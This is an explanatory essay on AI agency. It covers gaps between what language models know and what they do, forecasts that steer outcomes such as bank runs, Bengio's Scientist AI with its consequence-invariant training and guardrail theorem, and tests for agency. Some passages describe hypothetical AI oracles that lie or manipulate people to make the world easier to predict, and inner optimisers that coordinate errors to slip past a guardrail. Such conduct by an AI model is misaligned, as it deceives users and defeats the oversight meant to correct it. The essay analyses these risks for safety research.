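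The subtraction has no clear meaning, because the two figures measure different things. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on how the probe ranks the cases. The 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged, which also depends on the model's threshold for flagging a case. A smoke detector whose readings are always higher in a fire than at any other time has an AUROC of 100%, but it can still catch only 45% of fires if its owner sets the alarm threshold too high.

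However, too high a threshold would not fully explain Qwen's answers. With such a good ranking, a detector that caught only 45% of hazards should raise almost no false alarms, but Qwen raised them in 40 of 256 harmless cases.

The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, while the model's answers were right about 70% of the time. The answers were not much more accurate than calling every case harmless, which would have been right 64% of the time.

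The researchers first scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%, so about half of the apparent failures to act were scoring errors.

The probe's task may have been easier than it appears from the figures. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that only distinguished the physician's cases from real messages would be right 80% of the time. To reach 96%, the probe must have detected something more, but part of its accuracy could come from differences in writing style. It was also trained on hundreds of cases that the physicians had labelled, whereas the model had only a short instruction that didn't specify how cautious they wanted it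 to be.

Even so, the activations contained information that could have improved many of the answers, and the researchers tried to get the model to use it. They found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but setting the 20 strongest to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases changed none of the results. Strongly shifting the activations along the average difference between flagged and missed hazards worked best, correcting 19 of the 79 misses but making 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

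### What fails between knowing and acting

One explanation is that the model lacks a suitable choice rule, or has one but doesn't choose by it. The button game fits this explanation best. Gemma had the scores and the rule in its context, but a different tendency from its training determined which button it pressed. A program that picked the highest number from Gemma's written working would have pressed the right button about 89% of the time.

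*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang et al., 2025) similarly reports that agents which know about a risk often carry out the risky action anyway, including agents built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tang et al. added a separate step that restates the situation in more general terms, then critiques each proposed action before the agent takes it. This makes knowledge about risk part of how the agent chooses actions. The full system reduced risky actions by 55.3%.

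The model might instead reach the right decision and fail to carry it out. There is less evidence of this. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, divides the gap between reasoning and action in poker-playing agents into two steps, from reasoning to a stated conclusion and from that conclusion to the action. Nearly all of the gap was in the first step. In the maze, the model always made the move it had favoured at the last check before it finished reasoning.

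The third possibility is that the model never uses the information that a probe finds. In that case, saying that the model knew the right action would be misleading. This seems to be the best explanation for at least part of the clinical result, since changing the features linked to hazards had no effect on the answers. But it can't explain Gemma's calculations, which the model produced itself, or the cases where gpt-oss-20b correctly reported a wall and walked into it.

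The cause probably varies. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asks models factual questions about a situation and has them choose an action in it. It concludes that the knowing-doing gap "is not one phenomenon". Depending on the model and the situation, the model may fail to combine the facts, follow an irrelevant cue, or choose the wrong next sub-goal. In a text game about household tasks, one model could read the state of the house almost perfectly, and lack of knowledge was not what limited its score. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding a clean cup, raised the score by 16 points, and no number of extra facts raised it as much.

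### Frontier models and a blocked port

Gemma2 27B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 2.5 7B are small compared with the leading models of 2026, which can complete long tasks as agents, but bigger models may make such mistakes too. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, from October 2026, found that the knowing-doing gap was the main source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) measured the gap between knowing the right action and taking it in four large models from that year. Each model spent 26 simulated weeks ordering stock for an electronics importer. Its costs depended on six conditions it couldn't observe directly, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. It had to infer them from weekly figures like shipping prices and waiting times. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 and took one, and every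 unit the importer couldn't supply cost $20. The model had to write down its reason for each order, so the researchers could check both whether it had noticed a problem and what it did about it.

They compared each model's costs with those of two programs. A simple one always ordered enough to reach a fixed level of stock and ignored every sign of trouble. A more sophisticated one used the same weekly figures as the model to calculate the probability of each hidden condition. It then simulated about 200 possible futures, tried a short list of actions in each, and took the one with the lowest average cost. The score was

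skill = (simple program's cost − model's cost) / (simple program's cost − sophisticated program's cost)

In one simulation, the costs were $9,101 for the simple program, $6,932 for the sophisticated one and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the simple program, Claude saved $562 and the sophisticated program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169 = 0.26. A model that did no better than ignoring the signs would score 0.

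| Model | Hidden problems it mentioned | Average skill | Simulations in which it beat the simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, but their responses differed greatly. On average, two did worse than a program that detected nothing. The knowing-doing gap therefore persists in large recent models, at least on this task, though the two best turned much of what they detected into savings.

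GPT-5.4 often did too little. In 87% of the simulations with a jump in freight prices, it never used its option to fix the price in advance, although it mentioned such jumps in its explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week, and it was still paying for them long after the canal had reopened. In the nine simulations where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple program, it spent too much on air freight, nearly always in response to a real problem.

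Deb and Krishnan also measure the gap directly. In simulations with long disruptions, the importer ran short of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem. This is weaker evidence than the costs, because a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier. The importer also ran short less often in the weeks when the models missed a problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to cope with.

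Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control, not at working out the state of the world. But they counted a model as knowing about a problem if it named the problem in its explanation. To order well, the buyer also has to predict how long the problem will last and what each possible order would lead to. The sophisticated program had the exact probabilities with which conditions changed, while the models had only a description in words. Missing knowledge may therefore explain some of the models' shortfall.

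In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port and skipped that week's order by sea. It placed some orders later, but the blocked port held them up. Six weeks after identifying the congestion, it had no stock left but ordered nothing, because it considered the 104 units it had in transit more than enough. It was counting units held up by the congestion. The sophisticated program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared. Claude knew that the port was blocked but misjudged the consequences of not ordering.

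## How a predictor can come to steer the world it predicts

Unlike the models in the stock-ordering test, a predictor has no goal, but its outputs can still change what happens, as when a published inflation forecast leads shops to raise their prices. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020. It doesn't make a predictor an agent, as long as nothing selects the forecasts for the changes they cause. But a developer who only wants accurate forecasts can end up selecting them for those changes.

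### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability that savers will rush to withdraw their money from a weak bank (a bank run). In this invented example, if the published figure is below 0.5, most savers stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.4. If it is 0.5 or more, they panic and a run happens with probability 0.95.

Two forecasts would be correct once published. A forecast of 0.4 leads to a run 40% of the time, and a forecast of 0.95 leads to one 95% of the time. Honesty gives no reason to prefer either, but a scoring rule does. A common one is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. If publishing the forecast q leads to a run with probability p, then

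expected squared error = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. It is zero for both 0.4 and 0.95. The other term, p(1 − p), depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is, and a near-certain run is much easier to predict than an uncertain one:

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
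| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Even a forecast of 0.6, which badly underestimates the panic it sets off, scores better than the correct forecast of 0.4.

Squared error is a sensible rule when a forecast can't affect the outcome, because a forecaster then gets the lowest expected error by reporting the true probability. The logarithmic score used to train language models also rewards reporting the true probability in those cases, and it has the same flaw as squared error when forecasts do affect outcomes. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.67 for the forecast of 0.4 and 0.20 for the forecast of 0.95.

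Suppose developers test two versions of the system on 100 weak banks each. One version publishes 0.4 every time and the other publishes 0.95. The developers keep the 0.95 version because its average error is lower, although about 95 runs followed its forecasts, compared with 40 for the other version. They didn't want any runs, and neither version needs to contain anything like a preference. But because the developers compared the versions on what happened after they published, they selected a forecast for its effect on the world.

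The surviving version might still not be an agent under the working definition, since it may just have a habit of giving high figures. But a predictor selected this way across thousands of different questions would do best by working out, for each one, which answer would make the outcome easiest to predict. It would then be choosing its outputs for their effects. A rich world model makes this calculation possible because it includes how people respond to forecasts, and the selection rewards the predictor for doing it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the human example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

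Some ways of training on outcomes don't have this effect. Suppose the developers changed each forecast to match how often runs had followed the previous one. A system that started at 0.3 would settle at 0.4, and one that started at 0.6 would settle at 0.95. This procedure can end at the harmful forecast, but it doesn't search for it. The search begins when developers compare forecasts by how well each one did after publication.

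### Oracles and tools

Long before language models, researchers were debating whether a question-answering AI could be safe. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Critics commonly replied that software which searches for the best plan is already ranking possible futures, and that a person who can't check a complicated plan adds little safety by approving it. Branwen's argument that agents would outcompete tools came later in the same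 debate.

Much of the early work on oracles assumed a superintelligence already existed and asked how to contain it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that earlier researchers had assumed an oracle would need rewards for making good predictions in the future. Such an oracle could earn more reward later by lying now, if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world simpler. In Bengio's most extreme example, it tricks humans into killing each other because the world would then be easier to predict. The logic is the same as in the bank example, but over a longer period.

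One idea from this period was for software to erase a small random share of the forecasts before anyone read them, and for developers to score the oracle only on those. An erased forecast can't start a panic, so exaggerating wouldn't improve the oracle's score. But suppose the probability of a run is 0.3 when no forecast appears and 0.4 when people read a forecast of 0.3. The oracle would learn to answer 0.3, which is accurate only if no one reads it.

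### Facts and records of who said what

The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues first proposed in 2025, also keeps a forecast's effects from influencing its score, but this approach starts with the training data. Its predictor receives a statement, sometimes with context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05.

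Ordinary text mixes facts with opinions, jokes and lies, and a language model learns to continue all of them. The Scientist AI's developers would first sort every record into two kinds. A factual record is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven theorem. They would rewrite everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, even though the claim itself is false. Bengio and colleagues call this sorting and rewriting "contextualization".

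The truth of each claim then becomes an unknown that the predictor has to estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it gives a 5% probability to a certain bank being insolvent. A thousand anonymous posts say that the bank is insolvent, but their writers would have said so whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 5%. Then an auditor reports that the bank is insolvent. If the auditor would report this 80% of the time when it was true and 2% of the time when it was false, Bayes' rule gives

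P(insolvent | report) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.68

A language model trained on the same text would mostly learn that people say the bank is insolvent.

Contextualization is also meant to keep the Scientist AI's predictor from taking on a character's aims. A chatbot answers as a character who can have aims, but the predictor answers a factual question with a number, so it doesn't need to speak as anyone. To predict that David will write Linda a lukewarm reference, it still needs information about what David wants, but it would use this information to explain his letter rather than to write one.

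The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining the data with a prior:

P(statement | context, data)

The prior is a set of starting probabilities that favours causal theories with short descriptions. Together, the prior and the data determine the correct answer to every question, which is a posterior probability. That answer may be wrong about the world if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what anyone will do after hearing it. Bengio and colleagues call this independence honesty. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so they would train a neural network to approximate it. Another component, the Explainer, would generate possible explanations in plain language, such as "the bank's loans have gone bad". The predictor would estimate the probability of each and use these estimates in its answer.

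### Training that ignores consequences

During training, the network passes through many imperfect versions as it approaches the posterior. Consequence-invariant training allows developers and their software to choose among these versions using only the prior and a fixed dataset. They may not reward, penalise or select a version because of the actual or predicted consequences of its published answers. The developers who kept the version with 95 bank runs would have broken this rule even if they had never used the results to adjust any weights.

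The predictor can still learn about consequences. Because it treats the publication of a forecast as an intervention, it would learn in the bank example that

- P(run | do(publish 0.4)) = 0.4
- P(run | do(publish 0.6)) = 0.95
- P(run | do(publish 0.95)) = 0.95

Each of these questions has one correct answer, so the predictor can't improve its accuracy by causing a run. But something still has to decide which forecast to publish, and Bengio and colleagues assign this job to the scaffold. It looks for a forecast q that will still be correct after publication,

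q = P(run | do(publish q))

and finds two, 0.4 and 0.95. It then chooses between them with a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the one that commits least about the future. Both rules select 0.4.

Sometimes any forecast would become inaccurate once published. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more would prompt the central bank to step in and cut the probability of a run to 0.3, while a lower forecast would leave it at 0.6. Any published figure would be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the least inaccurate figure, which here is just under 0.5.

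The whole system therefore still chooses between futures, but in readable code instead of in the network's weights. Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that even a filter that only blocks or allows answers is "a kind of agentic thing".

It is less clear how the predictor would learn the three probabilities in the list. Its data predate its first published forecast, so it would have to use the records of other forecasters, such as credit rating agencies, to infer how savers react. But agencies tend to downgrade banks that are already in trouble, and that trouble can cause a run even without a downgrade. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating such hypothetical cases is an open problem.

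Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the probability that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. A predictor could make only correct forecasts and still steer the number to +10, by forecasting 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

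To exclude this, the definition requires that if up and down swapped places throughout the future, the forecasts would swap too. In this example,

forecast of "up" at position z = 1 − forecast of "up" at position −z

Steering to +10 breaks the symmetry rule, since the predictor would forecast 0.75 at both +5 and −5. But a predictor that always steered the number back to 0 would satisfy the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained network is bound to make lopsided errors. They also admit that the symmetry is hard to test from the outside. A bank run and a quiet month aren't mirror images, so the symmetry may give little protection in cases like that, and the plain rule against selecting for consequences would have to provide most of it.

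### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Even if nobody selects for consequences, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem in the July 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. The designers specify a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of that event, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that telling the user this will lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

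A predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the odds of the harmful event above a set limit despite the guardrail. To get past the guardrail, it would have to keep underestimating harm.

Bengio and colleagues divide all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. They then prove that at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

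Before training, when the weights are still random, some fraction of the networks in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction in any band. For example, if at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1.

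Before training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The hard part is showing that this product is small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated steps. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates this with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, someone moving at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, with 100 critical messages each, the guardrail might have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others,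 only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them.

Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the figure could be enormously different. A network's mistakes often have a common cause. If a network had wrongly learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, it might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If 1% of networks had learned this, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%.

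The Go example also shows that rarity before training doesn't guarantee rarity afterwards. Winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, yet training regularly finds them because it rewards winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to resemble accurate ones in some way. This is plausible, but it concerns what training is likely to do, and the theorem assumes that C_bad is small rather than proving it.

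Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a single band, but finding none would not prove it. The bands that matter most would be especially hard to check, because a random network almost never predicts well enough to be in them.

### What is assumed and what is unbuilt

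The inequality itself needs little beyond the limit on C_bad. The wider argument that the predictor would be safe and useful needs several other things to be true:

- The prior and the dataset are neutral. If someone had chosen the data so that honest answers would lead people into harm, an accurate predictor would give those answers.
- Contextualization works on an enormous scale, and factual statements keep their normal meaning on topics such as people's intentions, where nearly all the data are communication acts.
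- Developers can find a training objective that only the posterior satisfies perfectly, and can get close to it with the computing power they have.
- The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. This is not automatic, since many answers that each add a small risk could add up to a large one.
- It is safe to give no answer. A hospital that relied on the predictor in an emergency might disagree.

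An audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, and he named the problem of meaning. The network's use of a statement such as "this action is harmless" might gradually drift from what people mean by it. Bengio had arguments against this happening but could not completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare the predictor's use of language with that of an ordinary language model.

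Most of the system still has to be built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests of its assumptions to future work. The mathematical guarantees apply only to a network trained from scratch, which is expensive. LawZero also plans to adapt existing language models because this is quicker, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these versions would lose the guarantees. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building.

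*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of the interview, reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice than on paper. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving fast and are expensive to match.

### Planners inside the predictor

A network might acquire a goal it was not trained to pursue. To predict well on many topics, it has to find good explanations, and a general ability to search for them could take up less of the network than a separate trick for each topic. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training can produce an "inner optimiser", a search process inside a network with an objective of its own. That objective might be to find the answer that best fits the data, or it might be to find the answer that will keep people using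 the network, and both could produce the same answers during training.

Bengio and colleagues don't rule out inner optimisers, but they argue that one could do serious harm only by making the network underestimate danger in a coordinated way. Training penalises each of those underestimates and never rewards the harm they cause together. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running scheme harder to sustain. If an inner optimiser reasoned through the Explainer, people could read the reasoning. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in words, so they can't fully solve the problem of extracting its knowledge.

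This reply works better against a network with scattered errors than against one with an inner optimiser that is accurate on nearly every question. The second network would have a low loss, and a single objective would coordinate its errors. Multiplying the probabilities of thousands of separate errors would therefore greatly underestimate how common such networks are. A more relevant measure is how often training for accuracy produces a search process with the wrong objective, but nobody has measured this for a predictor of this kind.

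Another worry is that an accurate predictor must contain models of malicious agents. To predict a fraudster's next email, for example, it must represent what the fraudster wants and how the scheme works. Bengio and colleagues answer that the posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one. If the data suggested that a hidden agent was causing trouble, an honest predictor would assign a high probability to the resulting harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is a good reply to the idea that knowing about bad goals is itself dangerous.

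It is less reassuring about skill. To predict a chess grandmaster's move, a system has to be able to find strong moves, and to predict what an expert strategist will do, it may have to plan almost as well as the strategist. The predictor would then contain something that can take a goal and work out how to achieve it. As long as the predictor uses the resulting plan only to estimate what the strategist will do, it isn't pursuing the goal. But training could then produce an inner optimiser mostly from machinery that already exists. That is a reason to expect a larger C_bad, though nobody knows how much larger.

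Selection for consequences could also return through the market. Suppose two companies sell predictors trained in a consequence-invariant way, but one company's scaffold publishes 0.4 for weak banks and the other's publishes 0.95. Customers who compare the two track records will prefer the second. Bengio and colleagues require scaffolds to follow explicit, audited rules, so an auditor could object to the second company's choice. But their requirements cover how developers train and deploy predictors and don't govern which ones people buy.

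### A loop around the predictor

A user can turn an honest predictor into an agent with a short program:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the predictor for P(goal achieved | do(action)).
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.

When a goal is either achieved or not, the expected-utility rule is to choose the action most likely to achieve it. The predictor supplies the probabilities, and the user supplies the goal and the choice rule. A speculator who had bet against a bank could use the predictor to find the rumour most likely to start a run. The predictor would not have to change, and every answer it gave could be its actual estimate.

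Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, mentioned that people had once criticised the Scientist AI because it seemed too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio now treats the conversion as part of the plan. The next stage of the research is an agent that uses the predictor to identify which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

The loop picks the action with the highest predicted chance of success, so it tends to pick actions that the predictor has overrated. Suppose it compares 10,000 actions, none of which has more than a 50% chance of success, and the predictor wrongly gives one action in 1,000 a probability of 99%. About ten actions will have this inflated figure, and the loop will choose one of them. An error in 0.1% of predictions will therefore affect nearly every action the loop takes. If the guardrail also makes rare mistakes, a powerful search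 for actions can find those too.

Bengio proposes a two-part solution. The predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system could reject actions when the estimated reliability was low. Developers would also train the part that proposes actions together with the guardrail, and would stop it from optimising heavily where the guardrail was uncertain. In the example, this would work if the predictor rated the ten inflated answers as unreliable. It would not help with errors that the predictor was confident about.

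Bengio said in the interview that the same kind of mathematics can give guarantees for such an agent, but the July 2026 theorem doesn't provide them. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or "larger, more capable agentic systems built on top of the predictor". The paper also doesn't settle what happens when several of these predictors interact and each one's published forecasts become part of the world the others are predicting.

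## Tests for telling an agent from a store of knowledge

One honest predictor could serve both a regulator who wants forecasts and a speculator whose program searches for the most damaging rumour. An auditor who examined only the predictor would find no difference between the two systems. Researchers have proposed many tests for agency, and the tests disagree even about simple machines. Six cases bring out the disagreements:

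- a printed encyclopedia
- a weather model, which turns today's measurements into probabilities for tomorrow's weather
- a pre-trained language model
- a travel assistant, made of a post-trained language model and a scaffold that lets it search timetables and buy train tickets
- a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20°C and off above it
- a chess engine that searches ahead through possible moves and plays the one it rates highest

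Under the working definition, the travel assistant and the chess engine are agents because they select outputs for their expected effects, even though the engine models only a board. The encyclopedia, the weather model and the pre-trained model are not agents. The thermostat is a doubtful case. It has a target and affects the room, but its metal strip bends as it warms without predicting any effect.

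### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people treat something as an agent when this helps them predict it. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" works out what the thing ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will do whatever a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the thing's construction and the laws of physics. To test a system, the observer tries both stances and sees which gives better predictions for less work.

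The chess engine passes easily, because someone who has never seen its code can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. The encyclopedia fails, because it has no behaviour that a goal would help to predict. The weather model is a less clear case. Nobody could solve its equations by hand, but someone who assumes that it "wants" to be right can guess many of its forecasts from a satellite picture. The intentional stance is useful here even though the model does not try to change anything.

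Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

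Each probability on the right side of the formula is an average over many possible agents or devices. Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle that they moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent was heading for a balloon, while each possible device reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 12 in a million if it was an agent and 13 in a billion if it was a device. The formula gives a 99.9% probability that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because hardly any simple device would have reached it.

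On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The agent explanation was overwhelmingly more probable if the observer allowed for agents that change their minds, but otherwise the device explanation was. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and call it a subjective probability that reflects what the observer already knows.

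They place the thermostat "on the knife edge". "Heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as "keep the room at the setting", so neither explanation has much advantage. For AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The travel assistant should count as an agent for the same reason. The pre-trained model's result depends on the text. If the model is continuing a story about a jealous colleague, the colleague's aims will help an observer predict the next sentence, but those aims belong to the character rather than the model.

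Success at predicting past behaviour is also weak evidence about behaviour in new situations. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). Suppose a goal has predicted everything a system has done so far, and also implies that the system would cause a catastrophe if it could. Shah asked why anyone should expect that prediction to hold too. jbkjr replied that an observer could require the goal to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well, but would then need assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed. For safety purposes, then, the test needs to be combined with evidence about the system's internal workings.

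### Measuring goal-directedness

The tests above compare two explanations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In its simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1.

1. Assume that the mouse picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect cheese-seeker.
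2. Find the β that best predicts the mouse. Here it is about 0.69, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for running towards the cheese.
3. Compare this model's predictions with random guessing:

goal-directedness = average of ln(probability the model gave to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

For this mouse, the result is (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always got the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the measure gives the same score for minimising the utility as for maximising it.

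Scores add up over a series of decisions, so bigger tasks allow bigger scores. A chess engine with 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns could in principle score up to 40 × ln 30, or about 136. That doesn't make it 200 times as goal-directed as a perfect mouse, since a long game gives more chances to see evidence of a goal. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

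MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero towards anything it cannot affect. The weather model therefore scores zero towards tomorrow's weather, as it should. But its forecasts affect its own accuracy, so it could score highly if an observer picked accuracy as the target. Given a rich enough set of possible utility functions, any system that always gives the same output in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The tickets that the travel assistant buys would be a better target. An observer who picked the wrong target, such as the colour of the trains, could give a highly goal-directed system a low score.

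Observers also need to try out different policies in the system's environment, because they can't calculate the score from records of its behaviour alone. And the score can be high by accident. A thermostat stuck on "on" always does what someone who wanted a hot room would do, so if "on" and "off" are its only options, it gets the maximum score for a preference it doesn't have.

### Changing what actions do

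*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent by this test, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. An observer who considered only the rock's effect might miss this and conclude that it aimed to stop the water.

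Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, and it ends up where it chose 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter can test whether the mouse is an agent as follows:

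1. Let the mouse practise until its choices settle. It should choose right.
2. Change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, and let it practise again. Choosing right now gets the cheese only 30% of the time, so an agent will switch to left.
3. Make the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.
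4. Disconnect the mouse's choices from its movement altogether. If its choices still change whenever the experimenter moves the cheese, they are responding to something other than their effects.

The test of Kenton and colleagues reverses Flint's kidnapping test, in which a system's failure to adjust to an unannounced change is a sign that it had stored knowledge. Kenton and colleagues give the system a chance to learn about the change and treat adjusting as a sign of agency.

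The travel assistant should pass. If a message tells it that the "reserve" command now cancels bookings, it should use another command. Humans also pass, since an experimenter can tell them what has changed. The chess engine passes only if someone updates the rules in its code, which lets its search find different moves. A policy network with fixed weights and no search may fail even after such an update. The test therefore gives weight to a system's knowledge of what its own actions do. A system that has no way to acquire this knowledge can't adapt. This fits Richens and Everitt's later theorem that adapting well to enough changes requires a causal model.

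### Why the training process matters

If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on below 20°C and make a cold room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself. But its designers would have wired it the other way if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most products of reinforcement learning the same way. A trained network's weights no longer change, so its policy would adapt to a new environment only if it were retrained. A test that ignored the creation process would miss much of the goal-directedness of simple systems, because it often comes from that process.

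Including that process makes it harder to tell which part is the agent. If readers began using an encyclopedia's illustrations to decide which mushrooms to eat, its editors would add warnings to the next edition. The encyclopedia and its editors together would pass the test, but surely only because the editors are agents.

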